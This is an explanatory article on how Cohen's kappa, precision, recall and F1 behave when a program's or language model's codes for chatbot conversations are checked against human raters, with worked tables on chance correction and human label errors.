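# Cohen's kappa versus precision, recall and F1 for judging automated coding against human raters

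## What is being compared when a program's codes are checked against people's?

Precision, recall, F1 and Cohen's kappa measure how closely two sets of labels match. Researchers use them to decide whether to rely on a computer program's labels for a large body of text, such as a year of chatbot conversations. They ask people to label a sample of the same text, then compare the two sets of labels. Precision, recall and F1 come from the testing of classifiers, and they score the program against the people's labels, which count as the correct answers. Kappa comes from psychology and content analysis, and it measures how far two raters, here the program and a person, agree beyond what chance alone would produce. The two approaches can give quite different impressions of a program on the same sample.

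### Codes, codebooks and units

A code is a label with a written definition, and coding a text means marking where the label applies. A codebook contains the definitions, usually with rules about what to count and what to leave out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) presents a codebook of 28 codes for conversations between chatbots and people who reported psychological harm from using them. The team began with 53 codes and went through three rounds of trial coding and redrafting. The code for social isolation applies when a user says outright that they feel alone, misunderstood or cut off, as in the message "I feel like no doctor or anyone is listening to me". It excludes past loneliness and being alone as a practical matter, such as working remotely.

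Researchers also have to decide what counts as one item. Moore and colleagues coded single messages and showed raters the three preceding messages as context. Other studies code a turn (everything one party says before the other replies) or a whole conversation. The choice affects how well raters agree and what researchers can count afterwards. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher who had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Speakers in court interrupt each other constantly, so one exchange may break into several fragments, and her team could not settle whether to code it once or three times. They enlarged the unit to improve agreement, but a remark the jury heard three times then counted only once, even though repetition was part of what made it damaging.

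In careful projects, at least two people code the same items independently. This double coding shows whether different readers understand the codebook the same way. It is also slow, which is why researchers use a program. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need more than a thousand hours to check them all for a single code. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of a chatbot that helps people reflect, had only 17,930 turns, but the researchers still judged that too many to code by hand.

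Earlier programs for automatic labelling had to learn each code from examples, typically hundreds or thousands of them. A language model can start from the codebook instead. Moore and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same code descriptions that their human raters saw and had it score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a yes for most codes, and 9 or more for the most sensitive ones. From here on, "rater" means any person or program that assigns codes, including a language model working from the codebook.

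### An answer key, or one reading among several

In the classification view, the human label is the right answer. *Annotations, Evaluation, and Generalization* (O'Connor, 2023), a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages of a standard textbook, introduces this idea with spam detection. People mark each email as spam or not, and their marks become the "gold labels". The program gets credit for matching these labels, and any mismatch is by definition its mistake.

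The agreement view starts from the fact that people misread things too. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that if several raters label the same items consistently, we can infer that they understand the instructions in the same way and will continue to do so. They compare raters to witnesses. It is hard for anyone else to tell what happened when witnesses contradict each other, but witnesses who agree may still share a prejudice and all be wrong. Agreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy labels, whether it is between two people or between a program and a person.

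*Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* uses both F1 and Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. F1 measures how well a rater matches the correct category, while Fleiss' kappa measures only whether the raters match one another.

The answer key used to score a program can hide disagreement between the people who produced it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which two or three experts label each item and an adjudication step then reduces their labels to one. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of what players write to each other in a game of cooperation and betrayal, two people coded the strategy behind the messages. In one of the study's comparisons, they agreed on 77.3% of cases before adjudication. Afterwards every case had a single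 reference label, so a program scored against those labels is held to one answer even in the more than one in five cases where the two people differed. Adjudication can also change many labels. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), three people and several language models applied one codebook to whole transcripts. The codebook's author then reviewed the human labels in light of the models' disagreements, accepting 113 marks and ruling out 73.

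The classification view still has merit. An adjudicated label is often better than anyone's first attempt, because a second look catches careless mistakes. Some codes, such as whether a message contains a phone number, do have a right answer. Even for contested codes, some labels are plainly wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that a photograph of a tree is not a strawberry, whether or not anyone can name the species. But codes for conversations, such as loneliness, flattery or delusion, tend to be much less clear-cut than whether a message contains a phone number.

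### One table, five numbers

In an invented example, one person and one program each check the same 1,000 user messages for one code, "the user expresses loneliness".

| | Person flags it | Person does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Program does not | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the person's codes are taken as correct, as they are in classification, the program has 70 true positives, 50 false positives, 30 false negatives and 850 true negatives. Without those labels, the program and the person are two raters who agree on 920 messages and disagree on 80. By the person's count, the code applies to 10% of the messages, and this share is called the base rate.

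The table below gives five measures calculated directly from these counts, first with the person's labels as the reference and then with the program's.

| Measure | Definition | Person as reference | Program as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all messages with matching labels | 920/1,000 = 0.92 | 920/1,000 = 0.92 |
| Precision | of the messages the tested rater flags, the share the reference also flags | 70/120 = 0.58 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
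| Recall (sensitivity) | of the messages the reference flags, the share the tested rater also flags | 70/100 = 0.70 | 70/120 = 0.58 |
| Specificity | of the messages the reference leaves unflagged, the share the tested rater also leaves | 850/900 = 0.94 | 850/880 = 0.97 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 140/220 = 0.64 | 140/220 = 0.64 |

The program's accuracy is 0.92, but a program that never flagged anything would score 0.90. It would be right about the 900 messages the person left unflagged and would find none of the lonely ones. The problem gets worse as the code gets rarer. The textbook pages in O'Connor's slides give the example of a company looking for the 100 tweets in a million that mention its pies, where a program that always answers no is right 99.99% of the time. People who test classifiers on rare categories therefore use precision and recall, which are calculated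 only from messages that the program or the person flagged. Here, the person did not flag 50 of the 120 messages the program flagged, and the program did not flag 30 of the 100 the person flagged.

F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It stays close to the lower of the two. A program with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18, so it can't score well by flagging only a few obvious cases. In counts, F1 is twice the number of messages both raters flagged divided by the total number of flags from both raters, or 140/220. The 850 messages that neither rater flagged do not affect F1.

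If the program flags 120 items, the person flags 100, and both flag 70 of the same items, precision is 70/120, or 0.58, and recall is 70/100, or 0.70. Treating the program as the reference instead of the person swaps these two values. F1 stays the same because it depends on the two totals only through their sum. *RLIMS-P*, a paper on a tool that searches biology abstracts for facts about proteins, uses this symmetry to measure agreement between two human curators on 34 abstracts, since the score is the same whichever curator is treated as the gold standard.

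F1 is the same whichever rater is treated as correct, but precision and recall can change. Reporting the program's precision as 0.58 implies that 50 of its flags were wrong, but the table shows only that the two raters disagreed on those 50 messages. Whether it is fair to call those flags wrong depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Why raters differ

Some of the labels on the 80 disputed messages will be slips. For example, a user might write three paragraphs about a broken laptop and say in the middle, "I'd ask someone but nobody talks to me any more." A tired rater could miss that sentence but would correct the label if shown the message again. Raters can also apply a code that doesn't fit. One of Moore and colleagues' raters, like the program, saw friendly affinity in a message that included "I don't know what to believe with you anymore", but on review the team thought the code clearly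 didn't apply. Having the same person code the same items twice is the natural way to detect slips, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported such a check.

Other disagreements come from a vague definition. If the codebook doesn't cover past feelings, each rater has to make up a rule for whether "I was so lonely at university" expresses loneliness, and two sensible people may make up different ones. The remedy is to rewrite the codebook so that it covers such cases, as the isolation code does by excluding past feelings.

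Raters can also share a definition but set different thresholds. Two raters may both read "My flatmates are nice, but we don't really talk" as a little lonely and still disagree about whether that is enough to flag it. The program's threshold is written down, as a score of seven or nine, but a person's usually isn't and may drift over an afternoon. A difference in threshold often shows in the totals. The invented program, with 120 flags to the person's 100, may just have a lower threshold.

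Finally, the message itself may be ambiguous. "Just you and me again tonight" could be a joke, a sign of affection or a complaint, and a rater can't tell which from the words alone. Uma and colleagues give a real case from a dialogue about moving trains. One speaker asks the other to hook up an engine to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar, and the boxcar becomes the likely answer only some turns later, when a speaker asks to fill it with oranges. A rater who saw just the first request could not have known which was meant, and the speakers did not seem to mind the ambiguity.

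The literature has many such lists but no settled vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for unclear instructions and "impossibility" for texts that give too little to go on, whereas Uma and colleagues use "ambiguity" for texts that have more than one reading. Harvey and colleagues also add a source specific to programs. If a task exists to collect human preferences, a program's answer is the wrong kind of thing, however high its agreement score.

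The share of disagreement caused by carelessness varies widely. Uma and colleagues collect estimates from projects on grammar and reference that put annotator error at 15% and 25% of disagreements, and at 30% on difficult items. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) had a linguist identify why paid raters had disagreed about the offensiveness of 2,574 tweets. She attributed 12 cases to sloppiness and 1,699 to subjectivity, meaning the raters' own views and sensitivities. The count of 12 is probably lower than most projects would find, because the dataset's creators had screened out poor raters. Identifying the causes also takes judgement. When a second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets, the two linguists' agreement had a kappa of 0.591, which Sandri and colleagues call moderate.

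Some disagreement between raters disappears when they review their answers. The raters in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their conversational context, gave identical answers in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked which differing answers were compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. More detailed instructions do not always help with subjective disagreement, even when the task is classifying words by part of speech. Uma and colleagues report that ten linguistics faculty members disagreed on eight of the ten hard words they were given.

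When human raters make slips, it still makes sense to treat their codes as an answer key, but the slips need correcting because they distort the program's score. If raters disagree because they set different thresholds or because a message is ambiguous, there may be no correct answer, and calling the program wrong only favours one reader's judgement over another's. Any real sample of conversations will contain both kinds of disagreement, in proportions nobody knows beforehand.

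In 2026, researchers were using different rules to decide whether to accept a program's coding. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) analysed only the codes on which the program and a human coder reached a kappa above 0.60. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* used a relative threshold, under which a model qualified for a code if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between two people. Moore and colleagues reported several measures for one program on 560 messages, half of them chosen because the program had flagged them: a recall of 0.96, a precision of 0.61, an F1 of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.57. These figures range from excellent to middling, so a researcher has to decide which of them shows whether the program can stand in for a person.

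## How does kappa correct for chance, and how is it related to F1?

Two raters can agree on most messages without reading them. Suppose the person and the program in the loneliness example ticked boxes at random, with the person ticking 100 of the 1,000 and the program 120. Each would leave about nine in ten boxes empty, so on most messages both would leave the box empty. Unlike accuracy and F1, Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement.

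### Observed and expected agreement

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is calculated from observed and expected agreement. Observed agreement is the same as accuracy, here 0.92. Expected agreement is the share of messages on which the raters would agree if each flagged as many messages as they actually did but chose them at random.

To find it, scatter the program's 120 flags at random over the 1,000 messages. The person flagged 10% of the messages, so on average 12 of the program's flags land on one of those. The program leaves 880 messages unflagged, and the person left 90% of all messages unflagged, so the two match on another 792. That makes 804 matches, or an expected agreement of 0.804. Kappa is then

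kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.116 / 0.196 = 0.59

Artstein and Poesio explain that the top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached, and the bottom is the agreement beyond chance that was possible. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often. If both raters give the same one label to every item, expected agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. This happens easily when a code is rare and the sample is small.

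Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The person and the program disagreed on 8% of the messages, and would have disagreed on 19.6% if they had flagged messages at random. Their disagreement was therefore 41% of what chance would produce, and kappa is 1 minus that share, or 0.59.

Expected agreement rises quickly as one label becomes more common than the other. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, teaching material from the University of York, discusses a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If every member had called half the operations appropriate, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and the best pair would have a kappa of 0.65. If every member had called 80% of them appropriate, chance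 would give 68% agreement, the best pair's kappa would fall to 0.45, and the worst pair would have agreed less often than expected by chance. Percentage agreement therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how often the members said yes.

### Other definitions of chance

Vanbelle and colleagues describe three common definitions of chance as coin tosses. In the simplest, each rater tosses a fair coin for every item, so expected agreement on a yes-or-no code is always 0.5. For the loneliness table, this gives a coefficient of 0.84. In Cohen's definition, each rater tosses their own biased coin, which comes up "yes" as often as that rater says yes. In the third, which William Scott proposed in 1955 for a coefficient called pi, both raters toss the same biased coin, which comes up "yes" at the average of their two rates.

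Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa are nearly identical when the raters flag at similar rates. Using a shared rate of 11% changes expected agreement on the loneliness table from 0.804 to 0.8042, and both coefficients round to 0.59. They differ more when one rater flags much more than the other. If the program had flagged 300 messages, including 90 of the person's 100, kappa would be 0.35 and pi 0.31. The gap between 100 flags and 300 lowers kappa less because its chance correction uses each rater's own flagging rate, so kappa is never lower than pi. According to Artstein and Poesio, the choice depends on whether a researcher wants to know about chance agreement between these two particular raters or between any two raters. Statisticians still dispute whether any of these chance corrections is a good model of guessing.

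Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement as Scott's pi does, from the pooled label frequencies of all raters, but adds a small correction for sample size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The correction is negligible with 1,000 messages. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians each judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate and agree on 17, and the correction raises the coefficient only from 0.68 to 0.69. People choose alpha mostly because it handles any number of raters and missing labels. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa despite its name, handles several raters by counting the pairs that agree. If two of three raters flag a message, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the message's agreement score is one third.

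Kappa and pi can also be interpreted without reference to guessing. Blackman and Koval (1993), in *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*, show that both are forms of intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary in total. Under one standard model of rating, the two coefficients are equivalent in large samples.

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa treat every disagreement as equally bad. This is a poor fit for a codebook that rates loneliness as absent, mild or severe, because "absent" against "severe" is a worse disagreement than "mild" against "severe". In *Weighted kappa*, Cohen (1968) introduced a version that gives each pair of labels a penalty, typically from 0 for a match to 1 for the worst mismatch. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. Krippendorff's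 alpha can use the same kind of penalties.

Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information, and checks, where a speaker asks for confirmation. The two agree on 88 utterances, split between statement and request on six, and split between request and check on the other six. Ordinary kappa is 0.80. If confusing a check with either of the other categories carries a penalty of half a point instead of a full point, the observed penalty is 0.09, the expected penalty is 0.49, and weighted kappa is 0.82. For a code that is either present or absent, the only possible mismatch is between present and absent, so weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa unless the researcher penalizes misses more than false alarms.

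### Correcting F1 in the same way

F1 can also be read as a measure of agreement. The two raters placed 220 flags on the loneliness messages. If someone picks one of these flags at random, the probability that the other rater flagged the same message is 140/220, or 0.64, which is F1. Medical researchers call this quantity positive agreement.

F1 also has a value expected by chance. Random flagging at the raters' own rates would put both flags on 12 messages, so the F1 expected by chance is 24/220, or 0.109. Putting F1 through Cohen's formula gives

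(0.636 − 0.109) / (1 − 0.109) = 0.527 / 0.891 = 0.59

Correcting F1 for chance gives exactly kappa. The statistician Joseph Fleiss published this result in 1975 for Dice's coefficient, which has the same formula as F1.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the share of messages the person flags, q the share the program flags, and a the share both flag. The share neither flags is then 1 − p − q + a, and observed agreement is 1 − p − q + 2a. Chance replaces a with p × q, so expected agreement is 1 − p − q + 2pq. Substituting both into Cohen's formula gives

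kappa = 2(a − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

F1 is 2a / (p + q), and its chance value is 2pq / (p + q). Correcting F1 for chance and multiplying the top and bottom by p + q gives the same expression as kappa. The two match because, once each rater's total is fixed, the number of messages both flag determines every other cell of the table. Accuracy and F1 are then both linear functions of that number, so they become equal when each is rescaled to put chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

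Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, extends the result to precision and recall. A program that flags 12% of messages at random will find 12% of the lonely ones, so its recall by chance is 0.12. Its precision by chance is the base rate, 0.10. Correcting for chance in the usual way lowers the loneliness program's recall from 0.70 to 0.66 and its precision from 0.58 to 0.54. Warrens shows that both corrected values are weighted versions of kappa, with all the weight on misses for recall and on false alarms for precision. Cohen's kappa is their harmonic mean, here 0.59, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of the uncorrected precision and recall.

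Correcting for chance can change which of two results looks better. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, trained classifiers to spot distorted thinking, such as mind reading or overgeneralising, in people's questions to therapists. They needed to compare classifiers tested on different sets of texts, so they put F1 into Cohen's formula. When the task was to say whether a text contained any distortion, classifiers trained on human labels had an F1 of 0.768 on one test set and 0.813 on another. After correction, the order reversed, with scores of 0.515 and 0.475. These figures imply that random labels would have had an F1 of about 0.52 on the first set and 0.64 on the second. The corrected score is not quite Cohen's kappa, because it uses an average of the F1 for each label, weighted by how common the label was, and its random labels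 follow the labelling rates of the human reference, not the classifier's own.

### Adding messages that neither rater flags

Unlike F1, kappa depends on the 850 messages that neither rater flagged, because they affect how much agreement we would expect by chance. In the table below, only the number of messages that neither rater flags changes. The raters always agree on flagging 70 messages and disagree about 80 others.

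| Neither flags | Total messages | Observed agreement | F1 | F1 expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.545 | 0.200 |
| 850 | 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.636 | 0.109 | 0.592 |
| 9,850 | 10,000 | 0.992 | 0.636 | 0.011 | 0.632 |
| 99,850 | 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.636 | 0.001 | 0.636 |

When random flags are spread over more and more messages, they almost never coincide. The F1 expected by chance falls towards zero, so the correction removes less and kappa rises towards F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) established this limit in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*. They wanted to measure agreement when nobody can count the negatives, as when experts mark phrases in a document, and the limit helps to justify using F1 in such cases. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, plots the same rise for a table with an F1 of 0.849. Kappa starts at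 0.675 with 192 joint negatives and nearly equals F1 with 39,992.

Kappa is never higher than F1, because correcting an imperfect score for chance always lowers it. The size of the drop depends mainly on how common the code is. For a code that applies to 1% of messages, the two measures are nearly equal, so the choice between them hardly matters. In the 200-message row, where the person flags half of the messages, the F1 of 0.64 looks respectable, but kappa is only 0.20, which means the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance.

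When a study reports both kappa and F1 for the same table, a reader can calculate the F1 expected by chance by subtracting kappa from F1 and dividing the result by 1 minus kappa. *Pothen* (2026), which tests whether image-reading models can tell where cultural objects come from, compares an automated judge with human labels. It reports 89.5% agreement, an F1 of 88.2% and a kappa of 0.787, so the F1 expected by chance is about 0.45. The program that Moore and colleagues used to code chatbot conversations had an F1 of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.57, so its F1 expected by chance is about 0.4. A program that flagged the right number of messages but chose them at random would therefore be expected to achieve more than half of that 0.75.

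### What F1 gives to a guesser

Suppose a program flags every message. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That comes to 0.18 when the code applies to 10% of messages, 0.75 at 60% and 0.95 at 90%. Its kappa is 0 at all three base rates, because its observed and expected agreement both equal p.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a program that has no information about which messages to flag gets the highest expected F1 by flagging all of them. At a base rate of 10%, flagging 120 of 1,000 messages at random gives an expected F1 of 0.11, flagging 500 at random gives 0.17, and flagging all 1,000 gives 0.18. The expected kappa is 0 in all three cases.

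Some programs give each message a score and flag everything above a cut-off. Lipton and colleagues show that if the scores are accurate probabilities, the cut-off that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1. To maximise F1, a program whose best possible F1 is 0.64 should therefore flag every message with at least a 32% chance of expressing loneliness. The worse a program is at telling messages apart, the lower its best F1 and the lower this cut-off, so tuning for F1 alone can make a weak program flag a large share of messages. In a case study of 26,853 subject headings for medical articles, Lipton and colleagues warn that tuning for the average F1 across headings makes a program assign rare headings often if it lacks the information to recognise them.

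When one label is much more common than the others, a system can get a high F1 by always choosing it. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes language-processing systems that had to decide whether the word "water" was a noun or a verb. It is a noun about 90% of the time, and the systems labelled it a noun every time. This gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 0.95, but a kappa of 0. Suppose another system labels 1,000 uses of the word and correctly identifies 800 of the 900 nouns and 90 of the 100 verbs. Its F1 is slightly lower, at 0.94, but its kappa is 0.56. Which system is more useful depends on whether the application needs to identify verbs.

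F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. If the code were reversed to "the user does not express loneliness", the person and the program would agree on 850 positives and still disagree on 80 messages. F1 would then be 1,700/1,780, or 0.96 instead of 0.64. Kappa would stay at 0.59 because it counts matches on both labels. The F1 expected by chance for the reversed code is 0.89, and correcting F1 for chance gives 0.59 again.

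The positive label is obvious for loneliness, but less so for a code that separates users who accept a chatbot's suggestion from users who reject it, or for Lipton and colleagues' example of benign and malignant tumours, where mistakes in both directions are serious. Researchers who report F1 for such a code need to say which label they treated as positive, and preferably give F1 for both labels. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that observed agreement is a weighted average of the two F1 scores, with weights set by how often the raters use each label. On the loneliness table, the F1 of 0.96 for messages that aren't lonely gets 89% of the weight and the F1 of 0.64 for lonely messages gets 11%, so the accuracy of 0.92 depends little on agreement about the lonely messages.

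*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of many agreement statistics, proposes doubling F1 and subtracting 1, so that a neutral F1, taken to be about 0.5, becomes zero. This avoids calculating chance, but two raters who guess have an F1 of 0.5 only when they flag about half of the items. On the loneliness table, guessing gives an F1 of 0.109. The "water" shortcut would still score 0.89 on the new scale.

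## What happens to each measure when the human labels contain errors?

Kappa corrects for guessing, but people also mislabel messages they have read properly. People often argue for using kappa with noisy labels because, unlike precision and recall, it doesn't treat the human labels as correct. An invented example in which we know the true labels can help show whether these errors distort kappa less than they distort precision and recall.

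### A perfect program and a fallible person

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages truly express loneliness. A human rater has a sensitivity of 0.80, so they find 80 of the 100. Their specificity is 0.95, so they wrongly flag 5% of the other 900 messages, or 45. A perfect program flags only the 100 messages that express loneliness.

| | Person flags it | Person does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
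| Program does not | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

With the person's labels as the reference, the program's precision is 80/100, or 0.80, and its recall is 80/125, or 0.64. Its F1 is 160/225, or 0.71. The program and the person agree on 935 messages. Expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.875, or 0.80, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.675.

All 65 disagreements are the person's mistakes, but precision and recall count them as the program's. The 20 lonely messages that the person overlooked become false positives, and the person's 45 false alarms become misses. A perfect program's measured precision therefore equals the person's sensitivity, and its measured recall equals the share of the person's flags that are correct. A researcher who trusted the measured recall of 0.64 would think the program was missing about a third of the lonely messages and might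 lower its threshold, which could only make the program less accurate.

Kappa can be calculated without deciding whether the human or the automated coder is wrong, which is a real advantage when nobody knows. But the label errors here lower it from 1 to 0.675, a slightly larger drop than F1's. Giles Foody, a geographer who studies the accuracy of maps made from satellite images, argues in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* that kappa does not measure accuracy at all, and that chance agreement is irrelevant to whether a map is correct.

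### Two fallible people

Now suppose a second person codes the same messages with the same error rates, and the two people's errors are independent, so a mistake by one on a given message doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. On average, they both flag the same 64 of the 100 lonely messages (0.8 × 0.8, or 64%) and the same 2.25 of the other 900 (0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%). Each person flags 125 messages and they share 66.25 of them, so their F1 is 132.5/250, or 0.53. They also agree on leaving 816.25 messages unflagged, so observed agreement is (66.25 + 816.25)/1,000, or 0.8825. Expected agreement is 0.125² + 0.875², or 0.781, and kappa is 0.46.

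| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect program against one person | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.675 |
| One person against another | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The program agrees with a person better than a second person does, because only one set of mistakes lowers the program's agreement with the person, while two sets lower the agreement between people. Comparing a program's score with the score between people is a good idea, but it isn't a reason to prefer kappa, because F1 shows this difference just as clearly.

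The kappa between the two people is about the square of the kappa between a perfect program and either person. When two raters flag equally often, their kappa equals the ordinary correlation between their labels, with 1 for a flag and 0 for none. If their errors are independent, that correlation is the product of each rater's correlation with the truth. Here each person's labels have a correlation of 0.68 with the truth, so the kappa between the two people is 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46. A perfect program's labels match the truth, so their correlation with either person's labels is also 0.68. The program's kappa is slightly lower, at 0.675, only because it flags 100 messages and each person flags 125.

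### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

Some programs have scored above human raters, although many researchers have assumed that a program can't agree with people better than people agree with each other. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers that state this assumption, none of which cites any evidence. (This Cohen is Kevin Bretonnel Cohen, not the Jacob Cohen of kappa.) A professional literature search service couldn't find any evidence either, but it did find six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above the human raters. The median score of these systems was 0.84, and the median agreement between people was 0.75.

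These 20 cases are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the papers used F1 for the system and some used kappa for the people. In the invented example, a program exactly as good as a person would have an F1 of 0.53, while the people would have a kappa of 0.46. The program would seem to exceed the limit set by human agreement only because the measures differed. Boguslav and Cohen point out that kappa and F1 coincide when people mark phrases in running text, but not all of the cases involve that task. One of the systems judged whether people were lying, a task on which human raters had kappas between 0.01 and 0.20.

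Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoid this problem by using the same measure to compare the raters with each other and the program with the raters. In their simplest simulation, each item has one numerical feature, and raters are more likely to say yes when it is higher. Two simulated raters each label half of 1,000 training items, a program learns from the combined labels, and all three then label 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two raters and about 0.35 between the program and the raters. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.67. Because both raters followed the same rule, they could also represent one person coding everything twice, so a program can agree with a person better than that person agrees with themselves.

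Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder for the program. They gave the raters different thresholds, varied how consistent the raters were, withheld from the program some of the information the raters used, and added random noise to the program's decisions in half of the runs. The program still came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds widened its lead because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. In most of the eight exceptions, the program's decisions were noisy and it lacked information. The program also came out ahead in a setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between the raters, slightly different thresholds and a little missing information.

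Errors in human labels limit the kappa a program can reach with a human rater, but the limit is higher than people assumed. If raters are interchangeable and nobody's errors depend on anyone else's, the limit is the square root of the kappa between two human raters. For two people with a kappa of 0.46, it is 0.68.

The square root of the kappa between people also helps interpret results where a program agrees with people less than they agree with each other. *SIGHT* (2023) compared ChatGPT's coding of students' comments on university lectures with human coding, and ChatGPT's kappa with people never exceeded the kappa between people. ChatGPT's kappa was above 0.7 where the kappa between people was above 0.9, but only 0.3 to 0.5 where the kappa between people was 0.7 to 0.8. *SIGHT* concludes that the program's labels reflect the variability in human opinion. I would expect some of that, but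 independent human errors can't explain much of the gap, because a perfect program should reach about 0.84 to 0.89 when the kappa between people is 0.7 to 0.8. Most of the shortfall has to come from the program, perhaps because categories that people find unclear are also hard for a language model.

### Rare codes suffer most

The damage from label errors depends heavily on how common the code is. In every row of the next table, the program is perfect and the person has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95; only the true base rate changes.

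| True base rate | Program's precision | Program's recall | Program's F1 | Program's kappa | Kappa between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.675 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

When half of the messages are lonely, the person finds 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 25 others, so the program's measured recall is 400/425. When 1% are lonely, the person finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990. Those 50 count as misses by the program, so its measured recall falls to about 8/58. A real person looking for something so rare would probably flag less freely, but even a low rate of false alarms across many messages can easily outnumber the genuine cases. Precision is 0.80 in both cases because it depends only on the person's sensitivity.

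The same pattern appears in maps. Foody reports in *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* (2010) that errors in the reference data distorted recall, which mapmakers call producer's accuracy, most when little of the land had changed. In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), Foody simulated typical mapping problems and found substantial bias in accuracy scores. The size of the bias depended on how many errors the reference data contained, what kind they were and how common each class was. The estimated area of each class was biased too. Similarly, the person here flags 12.5% of messages when the true figure is 10%, and 5.75% when it is 1%. Researchers can correct such counts if they know the raters' error rates.

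### When the program and the person make the same mistakes

So far we have assumed that every error is independent, which is convenient but not very realistic. A message such as "Home alone all weekend, finally some peace!" could mislead a hurried person and a program for the same reason.

Suppose the program is no better than the person. It finds 80 of the 100 lonely messages, wrongly flags 45 others, and repeats 60% of the person's mistakes. That means it misses 12 of the 20 lonely messages the person misses, and flags 27 of the 45 messages the person wrongly flags. The two now share 99 flags, of which 72 are correct and 27 are incorrect.

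| Program | Measured F1 | Measured kappa | True F1 | True kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.71 | 0.675 | 1 | 1 |
| As good as the person, independent errors | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.675 |
| As good as the person, 60% of errors shared | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.675 |

A researcher using either measure would pick the program that copies the person's mistakes over the perfect one, because every measure of agreement counts a shared mistake as a match. Kappa's chance correction doesn't help because it uses only each rater's totals, and both raters flag 125 messages whether or not their errors coincide.

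Errors in the human labels can also make a program look better than it is, if the program shares them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy, but a guarantee like this doesn't hold if the program makes the same mistakes as the people. The copying program, for example, agrees with the person on 94.8% of messages but is right about only 93.5%.

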